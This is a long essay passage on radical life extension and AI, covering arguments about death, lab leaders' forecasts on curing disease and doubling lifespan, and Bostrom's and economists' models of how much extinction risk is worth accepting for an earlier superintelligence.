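Most people who want longer lives don't want living forever to be compulsory. Richard Ngo, who later worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in *Is death bad?* (2018) that the claim is only that people should be able to choose to postpone death, perhaps indefinitely. Someone with that choice who got bored could stop postponing death, but their boredom wouldn't justify forbidding others from continuing.

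An older objection comes from Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm us because we are not there when it happens. The usual reply, which Thomas Nagel developed in 1970, is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. That reply is strong for a child but weaker for a frail woman of 92, who would soon have died of something else if pneumonia had not killed her. If aging were curable, the same death might deprive her of decades. The size of the harm therefore depends partly on what medicine can do, so the first premise depends on the second more than it appears to.

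It also matters whose deaths are prevented first. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?*, Singer (2012) saw a strong argument for tackling malaria, measles and diarrhea, which kill millions of people in poor countries. By Nagel's reasoning, a toddler who dies of malaria loses far more than a pensioner who dies of heart failure. Singer discussed research on aging only after granting that rich countries will keep spending most of their research money on their own diseases.

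### Could anyone repair aging, and would it take a superintelligence?

Almost all biologists accept that aging is a physical process, but they doubt that it can be repaired. In December 2004, de Grey and S. Jay Olshansky, who studies the limits of human lifespan, published opposing articles. The Rational Argumentator's *Resources on Indefinite Life Extension* lists them as "We will be able to live to 1,000" and "Don't fall for the cult of immortality".

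De Grey tells those who find the body too complicated that nobody has to understand all of it. He sorts the damage of aging into seven types and proposes to clear each one out periodically, much as a mechanic can keep a vintage car running without redesigning the engine. His plan assumes that the list is complete and that the repairs don't cause new damage. The experiments with cellular reprogramming cast doubt on the second assumption, since doses that helped one organ in mice could injure another.

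Optimists' forecasts have also fared poorly. "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", by Bostrom, cites in a footnote a straw poll of researchers at a gerontology congress, which de Grey reported in 2004. Most of them thought it probable, or at least "not improbable", that scientists would be able to rejuvenate middle-aged mice comprehensively within 10 to 20 years. No one had done so when the 20 years ended around 2024.

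The premise that people can't manage the repair alone is odd, because several of the best-known optimists don't hold it. De Grey was counting on ordinary laboratories, and in Bostrom's fable human engineers kill the dragon. Kurzweil needs AI, though at first only the kind that helps design drugs. The argument only requires the weaker claim that human science would take too long for people who are already alive. That is easier to believe, especially after the missed forecast about the mice, but better tools or more money might also speed up the research.

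Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the fourth premise in 2008, coining the word "thinkism" for the belief that a great enough intelligence could solve a problem like cancer or aging just by thinking about it, without waiting for slow experiments on living things. Kurzweil replies that simulated patients will replace real ones. But researchers would first need many measurements of real bodies to build a simulation that regulators could trust, so they would still have to wait, just earlier in the process. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would also invent much better instruments, such as molecular machines. Perhaps it would, but the argument then depends on a second technology that nobody has built.

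A superintelligence that could cure aging might not do so, as Bostrom was among the first to point out. He warned in his paper that its makers might design it to serve only themselves, or might give it the wrong goal by mistake and end up with a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. The most direct route to a cure could therefore also kill everyone, which is why people who accept the first four premises can still reject the fifth. Bostrom answered that someone will probably build a superintelligence eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk in any case, but he didn't show that the risk is the same whenever it is built.

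### How the ideas reached DeepMind and OpenAI

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize (New Statesman, 2025). This is a founder's own account of OpenAI's origins, though Altman may have been needling Yudkowsky, who by then expected such AI to kill everyone.

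Proponents of this idea also influenced DeepMind's founders and helped them find funding. Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and Yudkowsky's institute founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Mic's *Human Immortality* describes a later summit at which speakers promised that everyone would live forever and called friendly AI the key to saving the world. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke at the summit in 2010. They met Thiel through Yudkowsky, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Legg has said that a book by Kurzweil persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI was coming. Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI.

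This is good evidence that these writers shaped the founders' view that superintelligence is possible, perhaps close, and dangerous. There is much less evidence that they passed on their views about death. Thiel is the clearest case, since he gave to both causes early on. Altman traces his interest in aging to experiments with the blood of young mice rather than to anything by Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, which resembles Kurzweil's ideas but also a good deal of science fiction. Kurzweil joined Google in 2012 to work on machine learning and language, which is little evidence of what Google's leaders thought of his views on aging.

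Elon Musk, another founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, had adopted the same ideas about AI. In 2014 he publicly recommended *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But in a 2022 interview he said that people should not try to live for a very long time, because most never change their minds and society would suffocate.

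## What AI companies say their models will do about aging

The people who run frontier AI labs usually forecast cures for diseases. Some also forecast longer lives, and a few talk about ending aging or death. Unlike these lab leaders, the people who first linked superintelligence with the defeat of death had no AI models to sell.

Curing diseases, extending average lifespan and curing aging are different claims, though news reports tend to conflate them. A company could cure cancer and Alzheimer's without affecting aging itself, and people could live longer on average without anyone curing aging.

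### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed forecast. He worked in biology and neuroscience before AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei's timeline starts only when someone builds what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

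To estimate the speed-up, Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist. He lists what could still limit progress once intelligence is plentiful: the time that experiments on cells and animals take, a lack of good data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, habits and clinical trial rules, and finally physics. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which grants a good part of Kevin Kelly's complaint about "thinkism". But he thinks clever researchers can eventually get around many of these limits, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require a live animal.

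His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits the number of these discoveries. The same few researchers make them repeatedly, often on small budgets. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams, or many copies of an AI, could work on them at once.

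If AI raises the rate of major discoveries from one a year to ten, biologists would make as many in five to ten years as they would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. Amodei is very skeptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The weaker step is his assumption that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. CRISPR fits that assumption poorly. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut chosen DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. More intelligence might have shortened those eleven years, but much of that time went into making the technique safe and testing it in patients.

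Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, a company needs a huge trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients, and regulators can move faster; they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks trials would be fast enough for his forecast if each drug took about a year and many were tested at once.

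This helps less with aging, as Amodei partly admits. Aging takes decades, so even an excellent drug would need a long trial unless researchers had a quicker way to see that it was working. Amodei guesses that the most important missing piece is a set of reliable biomarkers of aging that are "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that a drug couldn't improve them without also improving health.

### What he expects, disease by disease

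Amodei expects more progress against some diseases than others. He expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He suggests that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR to cure most of it in people already born. He expects Alzheimer's to become preventable, but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He predicts only "improved treatment" for heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease. He thinks most mental illness can probably be cured. People would also gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls biological freedom. He says he compiled the list without a rigorous method and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

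The last item in the biology section of Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling "on trend" for a "compressed 21st century". He acknowledges that it would require different methods, since the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths. As evidence that humans could live longer, he cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years. Once lifespan reaches 150, he thinks most people now alive might reach "escape velocity" and live as long as they want, though he says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

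A life expectancy of 150 fits the 20th-century trend only if the gain is measured proportionally. Life expectancy nearly doubled that century, an increase of about 35 years, and another 35 years would bring it to 110. To reach 150, Amodei has to assume that the proportional gain will repeat, and he gives no argument for projecting that rather than the gain in years.

### From Davos to the stock market

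In January 2025 Amodei repeated the lifespan forecast on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* and many other reports presented this as a prediction that lifespans would double within five to ten years. Gizmodo's longer quotation shows that he qualified the forecast. He guessed that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in five or ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right", and called the guess "not a very exact science". He then said that a doubling of lifespan is "not at all crazy" as something humans might achieve in 100 years, and that with AI "we may be able to get that in five to ten years".

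So "not at all crazy" described what people might achieve in a century without AI. Dividing that century by ten or twenty gives the deadline of five to ten years. If doubling lifespan would take people 300 years, the same speed-up would deliver it in 15 to 30. If aging cannot be slowed that much, no speed-up would help. The forecast also depends on the top of Amodei's range, a century of progress. If lifespan would double over a century at a steady percentage rate, 50 years of progress would multiply it by the square root of two, taking it from 75 to about 106.

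At Davos he also said that the physical world and human bureaucracy hold AI back. He gave drug development as an example, because a drug that an AI designs must still go through trials and approval.

He made a similar forecast in November 2025 on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026), he said that AI working with the best scientists could speed up medicine tenfold, help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mostly about AI's dangers, in which he repeats the definition of powerful AI and says such AI could be one to two years away. On that timetable, the five to ten years of medical progress would end between 2032 and 2038.

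During 2026 the public forecast narrowed to diseases and in one respect became firmer. In September Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a video Anthropic released for investors on November 10, ahead of its stock market listing, he said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called this impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

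EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay counted its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each of the four diseases. The new wording leaves out both. "Relics of the past" is a fair summary of what the essay predicts for most cancer, but it overstates the prediction for heart disease, where the essay promises better treatment, and for people who already have Alzheimer's. Leaving out the arrival of powerful AI may matter less. If Amodei thinks it has arrived or is about to, "less than a decade" from 2026 is close to what he has been saying all along.

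He had shown some distaste for this kind of talk. In the 2024 essay he wrote that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists. The Korean report *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026) says he wrote on social media in August 2026 that the best way to win over skeptics would be to cure cancer, but that saying AI will do it is a cliché that most people find deceptive.

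Anthropic's written statement to investors is more cautious than the video. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Turner (2026) quotes its main passages on biology in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. Anthropic's founders write in the filing that AI will greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The sentence gives no deadline, and its list does not include aging or a longer lifespan. Investors can sue over misleading statements in these filings, which may explain the word "potentially".

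### Hassabis, Altman, Brockman and Musk

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has limited his predictions to disease. When a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked him in April 2025 about the end of disease, he said he thought it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not," but he gave no figure for lifespan. He said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Ending disease would also require testing the drugs, making them and getting them to everyone who is ill.

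Sam Altman has put a lot of money into Retro, but his essays about AI hardly mention aging. In "Three Observations" (February 2025), he wrote that people can now imagine a world "where we cure all diseases". In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he considered what would happen if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. In "Abundant Intelligence" (September 2025), he argued for building more data centers and wrote that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power. None of these statements includes a deadline.

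OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4, 2026, that the next 12 to 18 months would bring "real significant strides" in biology, health and curing diseases, as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). He then spoke of "death becoming a choice" and said that all of this is possible. The 12 to 18 months apply only to the strides, and Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá ‘tornar a morte uma escolha’, prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he expected the rest to take some time.

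According to TechSpot, xAI founder Elon Musk said in 2026 that longevity or "semi-immortality" is an extremely solvable problem because the whole body ages in step. He reasoned that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so people are programmed to die and someone could change the program. But the body ages in step only roughly. The thymus, an organ of the immune system, starts to shrink in childhood, and the ovaries stop working around the age of 50, decades before most other organs fail. Tissues that do age together may do so because they share a blood supply and suffer the same kinds of damage, which would not require a program. In 2022 Musk had said that people should not try to live very long, which is compatible with his later remark because that one was about whether they could.

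The table sets out the main claims. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the last column turns it into dates.

| Who | When | Claim | Kind of claim | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10; most cancer eliminated | Cure disease | Powerful AI arrives and "everything goes right" | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI; 2031–36 on his fast timeline |
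| Amodei | October 2024 | Lifespan doubles to 150 | Extend life | As above | As above |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Lifespan "may" double in 5 to 10 years | Extend life | "If we really get this AI stuff right"; the doubling would otherwise take a century | 2030–35 |
| Amodei | November 2025 | Cures for most cancers, Alzheimer's prevented, perhaps lifespan doubled | Cure disease and extend life | AI works with the best scientists | 5 to 10 years of accelerated work |
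| Amodei | September 2026 | AI could help cure most diseases | Cure disease | None reported | 2031–36 |
| Anthropic's founders | October 2026 | AI will "potentially" cure several major diseases | Cure disease | Society manages AI well | None |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Four diseases become "relics of the past" | Cure disease | None in that sentence | Before November 2036 |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | The end of disease is within reach | Cure disease | "Maybe" | About 2035 |
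| Altman | February 2025 | People can imagine curing all diseases | Cure disease | None | None |
| Brockman | November 2026 | "Real significant strides" in curing diseases | Cure disease | None | November 2027 to May 2028 |
| Brockman | November 2026 | Death could become a choice | Cure aging, in effect | None | None |
| Musk | 2026 | "Semi-immortality" is extremely solvable | Cure aging | None | None |

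Most of the claims with dates are about disease. Amodei is the only one of these men to give a figure for lifespan, and he has no documented investment in a longevity company. Neither the best-known line in the investor video nor the founders' list of diseases includes the lifespan figure.

### What the companies are paying for

In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to use AI agents for work such as analyzing and labeling data. Its head of life sciences partnerships told Fortune (2026) that Amodei's 2024 essay had inspired him. By September the company had set up its own biology laboratory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), and 박 reports that it has bought several biotech startups.

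Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six partners, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, and says the company has begun looking for drugs itself. The programs it highlights are for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles. A treatment would help affected families greatly but would not address aging.

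Other work is more general. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal model had sped up more than 30 free programs for predicting and designing biological molecules, by a factor of about four on average, in just under four weeks. Aging researchers can use those programs too. If Amodei is right that a few broad tools drive most progress in biology, this work may do more for aging research than a small research program devoted to longevity, though its contribution would be hard to measure.

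The commitment is still voluntary. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The purpose stated in its filing is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It does not mention medicine, so the company could close its biology laboratory without departing from its charter.

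Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that Hassabis also leads, aims to "solve all disease". In 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, though the two drug makers paid only $82.5 million upfront. It raised another $600 million in 2025, in a round led by Thrive Capital, which later invested in NewLimit. Isomorphic's own drug programs have concentrated on cancer and immune diseases, while Alphabet funds work on aging through Calico. Hassabis hoped to have Isomorphic's first drugs in human trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026.

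The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger, but the Alzheimer's and data projects it announced in 2026 total only about 1% of it. Although Alzheimer's is a disease of old age, the only frontier lab project in this section that deals directly with the biology of aging is OpenAI's protein model for Retro Biosciences, which is small by comparison.

### Which forecasts can fail

Isomorphic's first human trial is due by December 31, 2026, the earliest of these deadlines. It will meet the deadline if a patient has received the drug by then, but a first trial mainly tests safety and would provide little evidence about whether disease can be ended.

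The deadline for Brockman's forecast is May 2028, but almost anything could count as a "significant stride". A fair test might be whether an AI-discovered drug has won regulatory approval or clearly succeeded in a large late-stage trial. OpenAI has not committed to either standard.

Amodei's cancer forecast is the easiest of the long-range forecasts to track, because his 2024 essay includes a number. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would be 18% lower after ten years, while a 95% fall over the same period would require a drop of about 26% a year. Nobody would expect that at once, since new treatments take time to arrive, but every slow year increases the annual drop needed afterward. If rates are still falling by 2% a year in 2031, they would then have to fall by about 44% a year to meet a 2036 deadline.

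The lifespan forecast can also be checked before anyone turns 150. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the current year's death rates at each age, so a drug that greatly slowed aging would affect the figures soon after many people began to take it. If Amodei's guess was right, life expectancy in rich countries should be far above today's 80 or so by 2035, ten years after the Davos panel. But he said only that this "may" happen, and only if people get AI right, so he could accept that the forecast had failed without giving up the idea. The timeline in his essay is even harder to check, because it starts when powerful AI arrives, and people can argue for years about whether it has.

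## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

If a superintelligence could stop people from dying of disease and old age, building it a year earlier would save most of the people who would otherwise die that year. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. But a superintelligence might also kill everyone, and a delay might give researchers time to make that less likely. Whether to wait, and for how long, depends on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the cure.

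Nick Bostrom argued for haste in his 2005 fable, in which a kingdom starts its missile program against the dragon too late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI and adds calculations. Bostrom had spent more than two decades warning that AI could wipe out humanity, so the paper shocked some people who had learned from him to worry about AI.

### A dangerous operation

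People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while everyone now alive will die even if no one builds a superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The surgery could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many years of better health. A sensible patient might accept a high risk, and might also delay the operation for a while if a more skillful surgeon was on the way.

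Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

This reply works only if extinction is bad solely because everyone alive would die. Bostrom assumes this for the sake of the analysis. The assumption comes from the person-affecting view, on which an act is good or bad because of its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, human extinction is a disaster for eight billion people, but the absence of later generations doesn't add to the loss, since nobody is worse off for never having been born. What Bostrom calls the impersonal view counts those possible generations too. There could be an enormous number of them, so on the impersonal view even a small risk of extinction may outweigh any benefit to people alive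 today.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Suppose that people have *L*₀ years left on average without it and *L*₁ years left if it works, and that launching it has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Never launching gives *L*₀ years. Launching gives (1 − *p*) × *L*₁, because people get the extra years only if nothing goes wrong. So launching raises life expectancy when

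(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. That estimate is slightly low, because a 30-year-old has already survived childhood. For *L*₁ he assumes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives about 3%, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%.

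The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI doubled people's remaining years to 80, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/80, or 50%. At 60 years, a case Bostrom also considers, it is 33%. At 50 years it is 20%, and if AI added nothing, no risk would be worth taking. The numbers are startling even without immortality, since a 20% chance of killing everyone is a lot to accept for ten extra years. But the argument does require AI to add many years to the average life, and whether it could is a question of biology and clinical trials.

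The average can also be high when few people benefit. Suppose the treatments reached only a tenth of humanity and everyone else kept their 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Nine in ten people would then face up to a 77% chance of death for no benefit.

### How long to wait

In practice, developers can delay AI without giving it up. Safety research could lower the risk in the meantime, but some people would die during the delay.

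A simple rule follows if success would bring so many years that one more or less hardly matters. A person then mainly wants to be alive at the launch and to have it go well. If the launch is today, the chance of that is 1 − *p*. If it is a year from now, the person must first survive the year, which has probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the yearly chance of dying. Say that research lowers the risk by *d* in the meantime. The chance of reaching the good outcome is then (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better when this is more than 1 − *p*, which works out to

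*d* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*), or roughly *d* > *m*(1 − *p*).

Each year, 62 million of the world's little over eight billion people die, so the annual death rate *m* is about 0.75% worldwide. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 0.0075 × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19.4% in a year seems a modest goal for safety research, though nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

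Bostrom's own models favor an earlier launch because they turn the 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year (*m*), more than three times the true rate. In reality, most people face a low risk for decades and a high one at the end. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of about nine years and a launch at a risk of 19% if *m* is 2.5%, but about 20 years and a risk of 6% if *m* is 0.75%. The better answer is probably somewhat under 20 years, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged.

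The simple rule also leaves out the ordinary year that people live while they wait. That year is trivial compared with 1,400 years. But if success would add only 80 years, the risk of missing out would take about half a year off the average person's expected life for each year of delay, while the delay itself would add nearly a full year. Waiting would then be worthwhile even if safety research made no progress.

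### Discounting and diminishing returns

Few people value a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, which gives later years less value. At a rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and the 40 years about 18. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. No other refinement in the paper's main models lowers it as much, so the 97% applies to people who value the distant future of their own lives as much as the present.

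He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which raises the break-even risk to 72%. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns. Hardly anyone would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that the second 40 years are worth less to people than the first. In health economics studies, the value of *n* years grows roughly as *n* to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. Bostrom uses 0.74, which lowers the break-even risk to 61%.

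The table shows how each step changes the answer. The waits assume that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The waits in the last three rows come from the appendix of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
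| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life after AI twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both of these, and diminishing value of extra life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits look fairly stable partly because of the assumed pace of safety research. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is zero in the first row, 29 years in the second, zero in the third and about four years in the last. The waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. Fast progress shortens the wait because the safety work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it because waiting reduces the risk so little.

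Even when the recommendation is to wait, the remaining risk is high. Someone who accepted every assumption in the last row and started from a 50% risk would wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

These models treat safety research as equally productive in every year. Bostrom thinks it will be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what that system will be like. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress would be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers ran out of tractable problems.

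If that is right, a year of delay at the end adds more safety than a year of delay now. In many of the scenarios Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is worth speeding up the early stage to reach the productive one sooner. He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a safe one usually passes. With such tests, the best launch date depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

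He lists many ways in which an earlier or clumsier pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would leap forward when it ended. A premature pause might also convince people that the warnings were false, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he concedes that the leader is only a few months ahead.

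This concession creates a problem for his advice. If developers race to the point where he wants them to pause, they may arrive close together, each afraid to be the one that stops. Bostrom also assumes the burst of safety progress, which is plausible, but he chose the lengths of its stages without data. He further assumes that a system powerful enough to be worth pausing over would do no great harm while its developers studied it.

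In one of his variations, Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit. Fewer people would die during those 50 years than during a ten-year wait today. Success in slowing aging at Retro Biosciences or NewLimit would therefore weaken the case for hurrying superintelligence.

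### Why the old and the young should disagree

The result of the timing rule depends on a person's age, because *m* rises steeply as people get older. A person of about 80 in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, that person gains from a year's wait only if it lowers that risk by more than 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points. The threshold for the average person was 0.6 points, and for a healthy 20-year-old it is less than 0.1.

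Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that a 20% risk would fall to 18% after one year. The average person should want to wait, and the 80-year-old should want to launch now. At that pace of research, the 80-year-old would want to launch as soon as the risk fell to about 33%, the average person at about 7% and the 20-year-old at less than 1%, though the 20-year-old would be well into middle age and less patient by the time the risk got that low. These people could all agree about how dangerous AI is and still prefer different launch dates, because they have different amounts of time left and different amounts to lose.

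Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Under ethical theories that give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, society should hurry more than his main models suggest. He also worries that if the people in charge are always reasonably young and healthy, each new group may have good selfish reasons to wait, and the launch may never come.

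### How much risk is wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about money in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He considers how long people should run a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

His answer depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year of consumption. In the United States, economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running the AI for another year then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth running. As people get richer, though, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the cost equals the gain and they should switch the AI off.

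How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. People would then run the AI for 40 years, until they were 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a somewhat stronger curve (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer, and accept a 4% risk. Under the stronger curve, well-being has a ceiling, and Americans are already fairly near it. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% from the start and people should never switch the AI on.

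Growiec and Prettner (2026) get even more cautious results in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They ask what one-off risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for economic growth of 30% a year, with the future discounted at 3%. The answer depends heavily on a coefficient for how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), the planner would accept a 45% risk. With 1.5, which they consider realistic, the acceptable risk falls to 0.28%, and with 2 it falls to about 0.001%.

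Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts the risk in exchange for wealth, whereas Bostrom's patient accepts it for more years of life, so these results don't directly refute Bostrom. Jones writes that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since people are trading one chance of dying for another, and it doesn't lose its value the way a second television does. When he assumes that AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 4% to "25 percent or even more", as he told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Bostrom's simple formula would give 50% for the same doubling of life expectancy. Growiec and Prettner agree that the gamble would be more attractive under any of their assumptions if AI reduced mortality, but they add that AI could also increase other risks, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

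The dispute therefore depends largely on whether extra years of life, like extra income, become less valuable the more one has. Bostrom assumes that their value declines slowly and that there is no limit to the total. Some people think there is a limit, and that someone who has reached 70 or so has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the optimal delay significantly longer. On this view, the young would have the most to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain. He answers that old age seems a poor time to be alive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which rejuvenation is supposed to remove. He also points out that very old people cling to life even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining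 year in exchange for excellent health.

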